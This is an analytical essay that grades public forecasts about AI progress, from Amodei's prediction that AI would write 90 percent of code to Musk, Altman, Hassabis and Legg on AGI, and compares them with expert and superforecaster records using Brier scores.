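The six months ended on 10 September 2025. A few days earlier, The Information published *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out* (Palazzolo and Drew, 2025), for which the reporters had asked Claude to assess the forecast. Claude graded it F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the forecast was far off even if the true production figure was twice as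 high. Rahul Sonwalkar, the founder of the start-up Julius AI, told the reporters he would not be surprised if AI was writing or drafting 90 percent of frontend code, the code for the part of a website or app that users see, but he thought its share of the code behind the scenes was much lower.

Amodei defended the forecast. That month he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range that matched the forecast only at its top. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all Anthropic's code, Amodei replied that it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Many news reports quoted his first answer without this qualification.

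Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined these statements in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025). It generously assumed that Amodei had meant only Anthropic, and drew on private conversations with the company's staff as well as his public remarks. It concluded that AI wrote around 90 percent of merged lines on a minority of teams, but more like 50 percent across the company. If every script that was at all useful is counted, the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, though this is hard to measure.

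These were informed guesses, and Redwood published no data behind them, but they fit what Anthropic has reported since. Redwood also expected the forecast to come true late, after nine to 15 months, between December 2025 and June 2026. If "three to six months" meant that Amodei's middle guess was four and a half months, he was implying about a 65 percent chance that it would come true within six.

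Redwood was more worried by the defence than by the forecast. It thought Amodei had an incentive to suggest that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly. It advised people not to put much trust in his offhand statements, even about his own company. That advice seems fair, because he could have asked someone at Anthropic for the number. But Redwood also praised him for making a prediction that others could check, and pointed out that people often misquote him by leaving out the "may".

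### The second deadline

By early 2026 some engineers had stopped writing code altogether. Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI had written all of his code for more than two months and "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic. An OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" also said that AI wrote 100 percent of his code. But an Anthropic spokesperson put the company-wide figure at 70 to 90 percent, according to *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026). Cherny's personal figure may well be accurate, but he runs the product and is far from a typical user of it.

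The figures were much lower elsewhere. Nolan cites a study in *Science* which found that AI had written about 29 percent of the functions (self-contained pieces of a program) in American developers' Python code on GitHub, the largest site for storing code. DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%* (2026) reached a similar figure for the first quarter of 2026 by averaging developers' own estimates at more than 500 organisations.

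John Gruber, who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, had put the forecast in his calendar a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it. In *Claim Chowder* (2026), posted there on 13 March, he concluded that AI probably was generating at least 90 percent of the lines of code written that day. He attributed this to people using AI to make apps and services that nobody would otherwise have written. Programmers might be typing as many lines as before, with AI adding perhaps ten times as many.

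Gruber gave no data. Surveys of employers seem to contradict him, but they mostly miss the software he had in mind, which people make outside a company's normal process. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025, and 275 million a week by the middle of 2026, about 14 times the 2025 average. If people were committing no more of their own work than in 2025, AI would account for about 93 percent of commits. Its share of lines could be lower, because agents may save their work more often and in smaller pieces than people do. Gruber's guess may still have been right for all code, but nobody has measured that.

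Anthropic's own numbers partly support him too. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, and in May Claude wrote more than 80 percent of merged lines. The remaining 20 percent or less could be up to 1.6 times the 2024 figure. Other automatic tools wrote some of those lines, but most of Claude's lines evidently added to what people used to write rather than replacing it.

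### The latest figures

The 80 percent figure from May 2026 is the best available for any leading AI company, because Anthropic explains what it counts. The company's leaders had been claiming 90 percent or more, but according to a footnote, their estimate included scripts and experimental code. Anthropic also argues in the footnote that 80 percent is too low, because the method misses some of Claude's work and counts machine-generated files as not written by Claude. If, for example, Claude wrote 82 of every 100 merged lines and nine of the others were in machine-generated files, excluding those nine would raise Claude's share to 82 of 91, or 90 percent. If the real numbers are similar, Anthropic reached Amodei's figure by about May 2026, 14 months after the forecast and within the range that Redwood expected.

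Google's share is somewhat lower. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) also cites a survey of 1,149 technology professionals by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code. Respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42 percent of the code they contributed in 2025.

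The most recent figure for the whole industry comes from a 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming software. *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (Cross, 2026) reports that AI wrote only 47 percent of new code, even though 90 percent of the developers surveyed used AI coding agents every week.

### Ninety percent of the lines, an eighth of the time

Many people took Amodei's forecast to mean that companies would need far fewer programmers. He complained in September 2025 that critics thought it had failed "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He told Benioff that a company in which Claude writes 90 percent of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", or even more, according to Briefly's *Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company* (2025). The engineers can spend their time on editing and on the hardest tenth of the code.

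AI can write most of the lines of code without saving most of the work. For example, an engineer might work 40 hours a week and spend 12 of them writing 1,000 lines. The engineer spends the other 28 deciding what to build, testing, reviewing colleagues' code and attending meetings. If AI writes the 900 easiest lines, the engineer might still spend four hours on the 100 hardest and another three telling the AI what to write and checking the results. Writing code would then take seven hours instead of 12, so AI would write 90 percent of the lines but save five hours, an eighth of the week.

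Even if AI wrote all 1,000 lines instantly and perfectly, the other 28 hours would remain, so the engineer could do at most 1.43 times as much work (40 divided by 28). This follows from Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process can't make the whole faster than the remaining parts allow. Redwood's post guessed that productivity would rise less than twofold if AI wrote 90 percent of merged code. A commenter expected at least a fourfold rise, because engineers still have to make sure that whatever they merge is good, but that checking takes time and is one reason the gain is smaller.

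Amodei broadly accepts this. In Patel's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, a February 2026 interview, he called 90 percent of lines "a very weak criterion" and listed the steps that lie beyond it:

1. AI writes all of the lines.
2. AI does 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including setting up computers, testing features and writing memos.
3. AI does all of the tasks that engineers do today, though they may find new ones, such as managing the AI.
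4. Companies need 90 percent fewer engineers.

He expects the last step to happen, but did not say when. He also estimated that coding models were making work 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months before. The estimate is more believable because it is surprisingly small for someone with a reason to give a large one. In the same interview he said that the 90 percent forecast had come true "at least at some places", and that he had made it eight or nine months earlier. The forecast was actually eleven months old, and his dating would have moved its deadline to November or December.

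Patel objected that compilers, which turn a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, already write all the lines a computer runs, and that nobody thinks they do all of a programmer's job.

Anthropic's staff have since reported larger gains. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 people on its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A fourfold gain would mean that the engineer in the example did 40 hours' work in ten, which is possible only if AI also takes over much of the testing, reviewing and planning.

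Anthropic says that reviewing code by hand has already become a bottleneck now that Claude writes so much of it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same problem at other companies. It used data on 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare how work changed as firms adopted AI tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the gains did not fully carry through to finished software or to employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers made more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision.

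### Which versions came true?

| What AI had to write or do | 90% by September 2025? | Essentially all by March 2026? | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code by professional developers everywhere | No (20–25% of production code) | No (about 30% of merged code) | 47% |
| New code at Google | No (about 50%) | No | 75% (April 2026) |
| Merged code at Anthropic | No (about 50%) | No (70–90% in January) | Over 80% (May 2026) |
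| All code at Anthropic, including one-off scripts | Possibly | Possibly | 90% or more, by its leaders' estimate |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Probably | Yes for some engineers | About 90% for Claude Code in January 2026 |
| The work of software engineers | No | No | No complete figure |

The forecast came true on time only for some of Anthropic's teams, and possibly for the whole company if throwaway scripts count. A think tank audience would not have understood it in either of those senses, and in its most natural sense it was wrong. The last row of the table should not count against Amodei, because he said at the time that programmers would still have work to do. He was much more accurate about the direction of change than about its timing. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80 percent in about 15 months, so a sceptic who expected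 it to stay low would have been further off than he was.

In January 2026 Amodei made a harder prediction, that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. This is a better test of how much work AI can take over because it concerns whole tasks instead of lines of code. The twelve months end in January 2027. The closest evidence so far covers AI research at Anthropic, which includes a lot of engineering. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports that in August Claude collaborated on more than 90 percent of that work, led 26 percent of it, and did none of it entirely on its own.

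## How accurate are leaders' forecasts, and are other forecasters better?

Technology leaders have mostly predicted advances earlier than they came, usually by months for what AI models can do and by years for driverless cars. Most other forecasters expected AI's abilities to grow more slowly than they did, and some were decades off on mathematics. There is limited evidence on the leaders' accuracy, though, because few of their forecasts have both come due and been clear enough to score.

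### What a fair score needs

Amodei's forecast about code had a number and a deadline, but people still disagree about whether it came true because he didn't say whose code he meant. Scoring a forecast fairly requires a date and an event that believers and sceptics would both recognise. It also requires a probability, because a leader who says that something "may" happen can claim to have been right either way. A fair score covers everything the person predicted, since it is easy to select only their famous hits or only their famous misses.

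The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 means being certain and wrong every time, and someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

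AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. It has graded four that were due in 2025. Suppose a confident forecaster had given each of the four a 90 percent chance of coming true, and a cautious one 30 percent.

| Event, by its 2025 deadline | Did it happen? | Confident (90%) | Cautious (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
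| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Yes | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| AI writes 90 percent of code | No | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| AI is smarter than any human | No | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| AI agents join the workforce | No | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The cautious forecaster wins easily. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) describes four more events, all from 2026: AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics, AI scored over 90 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, AI reached a time horizon of three hours at an 80 percent success rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $90 billion in annualised revenue. If the two forecasters had given these events the same 90 and 30 percent, their scores over all eight events would be 0.31 and 0.34. The confident forecaster would then be slightly ahead, although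 neither would have changed their approach, and both would have done worse than someone who said 50 percent every time.

### Musk on cars and superintelligence

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told Fortune that the company's cars would have "complete autonomy in approximately two years". In October 2016 he said that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

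Tesla did not make the drive in 2017 and had no robotaxis in 2020. It began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in the front seat of each car. The next month Musk said the service would probably reach half the American population by the end of the year. By then, it covered parts of Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Musk was roughly right about when the first robotaxis would arrive, since Waymo opened its driverless service in 2020, the year he had named. He was wrong about which company would run them and how many there would be. But his forecasts were about Tesla's cars, and customers and shareholders have sued the company over those forecasts. Repeating a forecast until it comes true doesn't help his record much either. A forecaster who gives "next year" a 90 percent chance ten years in a row, and is right only in the tenth,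 has a Brier score of 0.73.

Musk has also moved his deadlines for AI. In 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". The researcher Jessica Taylor, who reviews AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong under the username jessicata, judged this one mostly false but added that AI's uneven abilities make the prediction hard to evaluate. During 2025 Musk said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as "smarter than any human at anything", might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

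The deadline for Musk's forecast is the end of December 2026. AI has now proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, but "anything" covers much more than theorems. In August, Claude still did none of Anthropic's AI research entirely on its own, so the forecast as Musk worded it will almost certainly fail.

It is too early to judge his longer-range claims. *Introducing LEAP*, a 2025 post about a forecasting panel, quotes him putting the chance that AI exceeds the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030 at "~100%". A forecast of 100 percent gets the worst possible score if the event does not happen. In August 2025 he agreed with a user who wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030.

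### Altman on agents and research interns

Sam Altman wrote in a January 2025 essay, *Reflections*, that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss, which is fair for most kinds of work. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that few people used the general-purpose ChatGPT agent OpenAI released in July 2025. But in programming, Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September 2025, so the "first" agents arguably had joined the workforce. Altman could reasonably dispute the grade for that reason, and because he wrote only that this "may" happen.

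In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he warned that the company might totally fail. September has passed, but whether OpenAI met the first goal is still open to argument because Altman gave no test that an intern would have to pass. By August OpenAI's agents were already putting in more workdays than the people in its research organisation, which sounds like more than an intern's contribution. But workdays measure effort rather than useful results, and a human intern can take on a small project without someone breaking it into tasks. Altman was also stating a goal rather than a forecast, and people often set goals that they expect to miss.

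Altman's main forecast about AGI is also unresolved. In January 2025 he said it would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029.

### Hassabis and Legg on AGI

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, have forecast dates for AGI often enough that outsiders can follow how their views changed.

| Who and when | Forecast | What it implies |
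|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Most likely in the mid-2020s | Average estimate near 2028 |
| Hassabis, August 2025 | Perhaps five to ten years, possibly the lower end | 2030–2035 |
| Legg, December 2025 | 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 | Full AGI three to six years later |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
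| Legg, November 2026 | 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 | Most likely by the end of 2027 |

Hassabis has kept to a demanding definition of AGI. In January he said it must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can", including those of great scientists and artists (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said then that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and might need one or two more breakthroughs, such as in continuous learning and long-term memory. Nine months later he expected AGI within three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon'*). The middle of his range had moved from about 2033 to 2029. None of his dates has arrived, so nobody can score his forecasts yet, but he evidently thinks his January estimate was too cautious.

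Legg's forecast has been stable since 2009, when neural networks could barely recognise objects in photographs and most AI researchers thought that human-level AI was much further away. The chart in AIgazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline* shows his probability of AGI passing 50 percent in the late 2020s. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports his November forecast, a 65 percent chance of minimal AGI before 2028. That forecast will have a Brier score of 0.12 if minimal AGI arrives by then, and 0.42 if it doesn't.

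Whether Legg is right depends partly on the definition of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, and full AGI as one also capable of exceptional achievements, such as new scientific theories. Legg estimates that full AGI would follow in the early 2030s. If his 2009 forecast was for full AGI, it was a few years too early even by his current estimate.

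Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports April and May results from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 300 experts. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive, expected it in 2050, 22 years later than Legg. LEAP's definition is stricter than Legg's minimal AGI, requiring a system to beat a 90th-percentile professional on 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person. That explains some of the gap between Legg and the panel, but probably not all of it.

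### Forecasts that were too low

People with no AI company to promote have often erred in the other direction, by underestimating progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on standard tests. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. Steinhardt reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the best model got 50.3 percent. Their forecast for MMLU, a broad exam in school and university subjects, was also too low, at 57.1 percent against a result of 67.5 percent.

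The next year's results were more encouraging. Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023, and both he and the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus were well calibrated, meaning results fell within their stated ranges about as often as they should. The professional forecasters were too low again on MMLU, but they had made their 2023 forecasts in 2021, without the benefit of seeing the first year's surprise.

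A larger tournament in 2022 included 169 domain experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the first 38 results. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. On that question, the superforecasters' Brier score, a measure of forecast error, was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

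The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Clean hydrogen also cost much more than they had predicted. So they underestimated progress in what Thiel called the world of bits and overestimated it in the world of stuff. Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than a rule that just extended the current trend.

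The LEAP panel began in 2025, and its forecasts have already been too low on several tests. According to *Introducing LEAP*, fewer than a quarter of the panel's experts expected AI to have nearly mastered FrontierMath by the end of 2030. By September 2026, AI had scored 94 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the boldest quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by 2030. According to Todd, AI had reached 53 percent by the end of 2025. In spring 2026, the panel expected AI to reach a time horizon of about three and a half hours at 80 percent success by the end of the year. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed.

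People who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people. Most were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They overestimated the score on one programming test (88 percent against an actual 80.9) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62 against 82). Their biggest error was expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, when the companies reached $30.4 billion.

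*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 percent. But the largest AI company was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion, far more than the $38 billion the scenario predicted for September 2026.

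Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public were the furthest off, experts were closer but still too slow, and company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He suggests reading a leader's "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits this rule if he meant Anthropic's own code, which probably reached 90 percent after about 14 months. Musk's forecast of driverless cars in two years doesn't fit, because Tesla took nine and a half years to offer even a small service with an employee on board. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding the optimists right, but he also reports that several of his own forecasts were too slow.

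### The mathematics results of 2026

Mathematics surprised forecasters most. In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45 percent of the manuscripts included proofs that a computer can check. One proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many problems no fast method can find even slightly better approximate answers than existing methods do.

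Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, mostly with a single prompt. The model made headway on about 9 percent of them. Companies seldom reveal how many attempts their successes took.

On 26 October OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another Millennium problem, and the other half was still open in late November. In November AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers that is also a Millennium problem. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies (VentureBeat, *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days*, 2026). On 4 December an OpenAI model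 disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026).

AI had settled two and a half Millennium problems in about three months, while mathematicians without it had solved one in the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. Many people had predicted when AI would solve its first Millennium problem.

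| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When AI would solve a Millennium problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | About 2050 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | Within 12 to 18 months |
| LEAP's experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |

The 2023 researchers took part in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* gives their forecast as 27 years, and 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals. Todd reports the December 2024 survey, which forecast an even later date. Both groups had published AI research, but their knowledge of the field did not prevent an error of more than twenty years.

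Hassabis's forecast was the most accurate of those in the table. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that he said DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. AI solved it about two months after his deadline, but OpenAI reached the solution before DeepMind.

Eric Schmidt, who had debated Thiel in 2012, was also nearly right when he said in 2025 that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. According to Todd, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, called this forecast "pure fantasy". The Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to "say anything serious" about the Millennium problems, but it did so 15 months later.

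OpenAI's own forecast was also too low. In November 2025 the company expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its model solved Navier–Stokes ten months after that forecast. This is a counterexample to the view that AI companies always exaggerate.

LEAP's panel was less wrong than the table suggests. Clay's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, and many panellists thought this made 2027 almost impossible, however good AI became. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), where 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035, similarly requires a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result, and also requires the AI to work independently. Some of the forecasters' caution was therefore about journals and prize committees.

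Scores based on a single deadline can also mislead. Aidan McLau gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was about nine months early, and his Brier score for 2025 is 0.36. A researcher who expected the first solution in 2054 might have said 1 percent for 2025 and would get a nearly perfect score of almost zero. Asking both forecasters for probabilities at several dates, as LEAP does, would be fairer because the researcher would then score badly on every later deadline.

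### What systematic reviews found

jessicata reviewed eleven predictions for 2025 and graded one correct, one partly correct and nine wrong. Eight of the nine overestimated AI, and the other was her own, which underestimated language models. Marcus, though badly wrong about mathematics, made the correct prediction, that no AI would manage more than four of a list of ten difficult tasks by the end of the year. jessicata describes her collection as a convenience sample and warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot to happen.

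State of AI Report (2026), an annual review, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them all in the next edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits (48 percent), 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. With half credit for the partly right ones, the score is 57 percent. On the same basis, predictions about what the industry would do scored 75 percent, while those about investment and geopolitics scored 38 percent each. Many of the misses came true later than predicted. In 2023, for example, the report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but it took longer.

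The authors grade themselves, perhaps generously, but they publish every prediction and the reason for each verdict. They do not attach probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Getting 48 percent right is not necessarily a mediocre result, because most of the events they predicted were unlikely. Predicting each year that no large merger would collapse would produce a higher percentage but tell readers much less.

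AGI forecasts have no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, reviews surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. Nearly all of them have moved towards earlier dates, but too few forecasts have been resolved for anyone to know which methods work. The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 researcher survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Presenting the same definition differently can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

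Professional forecasters can make mistakes with wording too. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched reality, and the average answer was 23 percent. The institute at first reported this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. It corrected the report after readers pointed out under *Introducing LEAP* that someone can be nearly certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose the rapid scenario without believing that the scenario has a 23 percent chance of happening.

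In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Richard Albright had a panel judge the list. The panel found that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament similarly expected too much of hydrogen and carbon capture and too little of AI. Extrapolation seems to work better for computers than for most other technologies.

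Past predictions about AI were less successful. In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third predicted it 15 to 25 years after the forecast was made, regardless of the decade, and experts' forecasts were similar to everyone else's. If the predicted date keeps moving later as time passes, that is a reason to doubt the forecast. The date implied by Hassabis's "five to ten years" moved later briefly, between August 2025 and January 2026, but his October forecast put it much sooner.

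### Why have leaders been too early?

Incentives seem to explain some of these forecasts, but not all of them. A leader who promises a breakthrough next year can raise money and attract engineers, and usually faces few consequences for being wrong. This fits Musk's record, because his missed predictions about Tesla were all too optimistic for a decade. It also fits Hassabis's, since Alphabet pays for DeepMind and he has had less need to win over outside investors than Altman or Amodei. For most of this period, he gave the longest timelines of the three. But incentives do not easily explain why he has since shortened his estimate to two or three years, with Alphabet still paying for DeepMind, or why OpenAI predicted only "very small discoveries" for 2026.

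Leaders also see models months before the public does, which may be why Hassabis was so close on Navier–Stokes when AI researchers were decades out. Inside information should make forecasts more accurate, not systematically early, but it could cause errors if people inside a company see its best demonstrations every day and few of its failures. Being close to a technology doesn't guarantee good judgement about it. Sarma and colleagues cite a METR trial in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

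If incentives or inside knowledge affected everyone at AI companies, their staff should forecast differently from other experts. LEAP found no clear sign of this. It compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy experts on each question, and 7.8 percent of the 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, against about 5 percent expected by chance alone. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparisons could easily have missed a real difference between their forecasts and those of other experts. Staff who answer a survey also have less to gain from a bold forecast than a chief executive speaking publicly.

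Another explanation is that leaders confuse what a system can do with what people will soon use it for. A car can complete a hard route in a demonstration long before a company will put it on the road with nobody responsible for watching it. Altman's agents could do impressive tasks in 2025 before many offices had a use for them. But this doesn't explain Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, because that claim was about ability. Forecasters also don't always expect adoption too soon, since even enthusiasts underestimated AI companies' revenue by nearly half.

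People who expect AI to advance quickly may also be more likely to found AI companies, and reporters may be more likely to quote the boldest of them. A leader could then sincerely believe a forecast that was too early, and changing the incentives would not improve it.

The available data can't distinguish between these explanations, because there are only four records and few settled forecasts, and each explanation predicts dates that are too early. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that most of its experts' forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies expect, but this gap doesn't show why either group holds its view. Private forecasts would help. If a chief executive gave sealed probabilities to a panel like this one and announced earlier dates in public than those probabilities implied, incentives would be the likelier cause. If the private and public forecasts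 matched and both were too early, an honest mistake would be more likely.

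## Do leaders' claims change what the public and investors expect?

Executives often repeat each other's claims about future progress, usually without the original qualifications. It is harder to show that the claims change what anyone else expects. In the most relevant experiment, Americans who read that AI might replace workers by 2026 were no more worried than those who read that it might do so by 2060. Share prices sometimes move sharply after a leader speaks, but researchers have mostly studied narrower announcements, such as a company's plan to invest in AI.

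### A century of progress in a decade

In October 2024 Amodei predicted rapid medical progress, which he called "the compressed 21st century". On 30 September 2026 Dan Schulman, the chief executive of the phone company Verizon, told a business audience in Detroit to expect "the collapse of the 21st century in the next five to 10 years". The interviewer had to ask what he meant by collapse, and Schulman explained that 100 years of progress would happen in that time (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘This revolution is happening in years, not decades’*).

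Schulman's version of the claim is much bolder than Amodei's. Amodei wrote only about biology and medicine, gave a range of 50 to 100 years, and counted from the arrival of sufficiently powerful AI. Schulman kept the 100-year figure, applied it to progress in general, and counted from the present, even though he thought AGI was still six to 18 months away.

The wording is so close that Schulman probably got the idea from Amodei, directly or through others, but he could have found it elsewhere. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argued in March 2025 that AI might produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Amodei had also simplified his own claim by January 2025, when he talked at the World Economic Forum in Davos about 100 years of progress in biology and no longer mentioned 50.

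Executives don't accept everything they hear from AI companies, though. In January 2026, Amodei said at Davos that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Kahn (2026), who talked to senior executives there, writes in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast* that few of them seemed to agree. Kahn thought Amodei might misjudge how quickly other companies can adopt AI, and cited Amodei's forecast about code as an example.

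One of the executives Kahn met, Ravi Kumar, who runs the technology services company Cognizant, said he was hiring more graduates than ever, but also that American companies could gain $4.5 trillion in productivity even if AI models never improved again. That second claim is about the capability overhang, and Cognizant makes money by helping companies close it. The executives at Davos may have chosen claims that suited their own businesses. Schulman's forecast suited his too, since he used it to argue that Verizon had to reorganise.

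### Has the singularity begun?

In 2026 several leaders moved from predicting the singularity to saying it had begun. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Elon Musk saying in January that "we have entered the singularity". In July Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that it had begun on 1 January. Jack Clark of Anthropic told an International Monetary Fund audience in October that it had begun that year. Demis Hassabis said only that humanity was in the "foothills" of the singularity.

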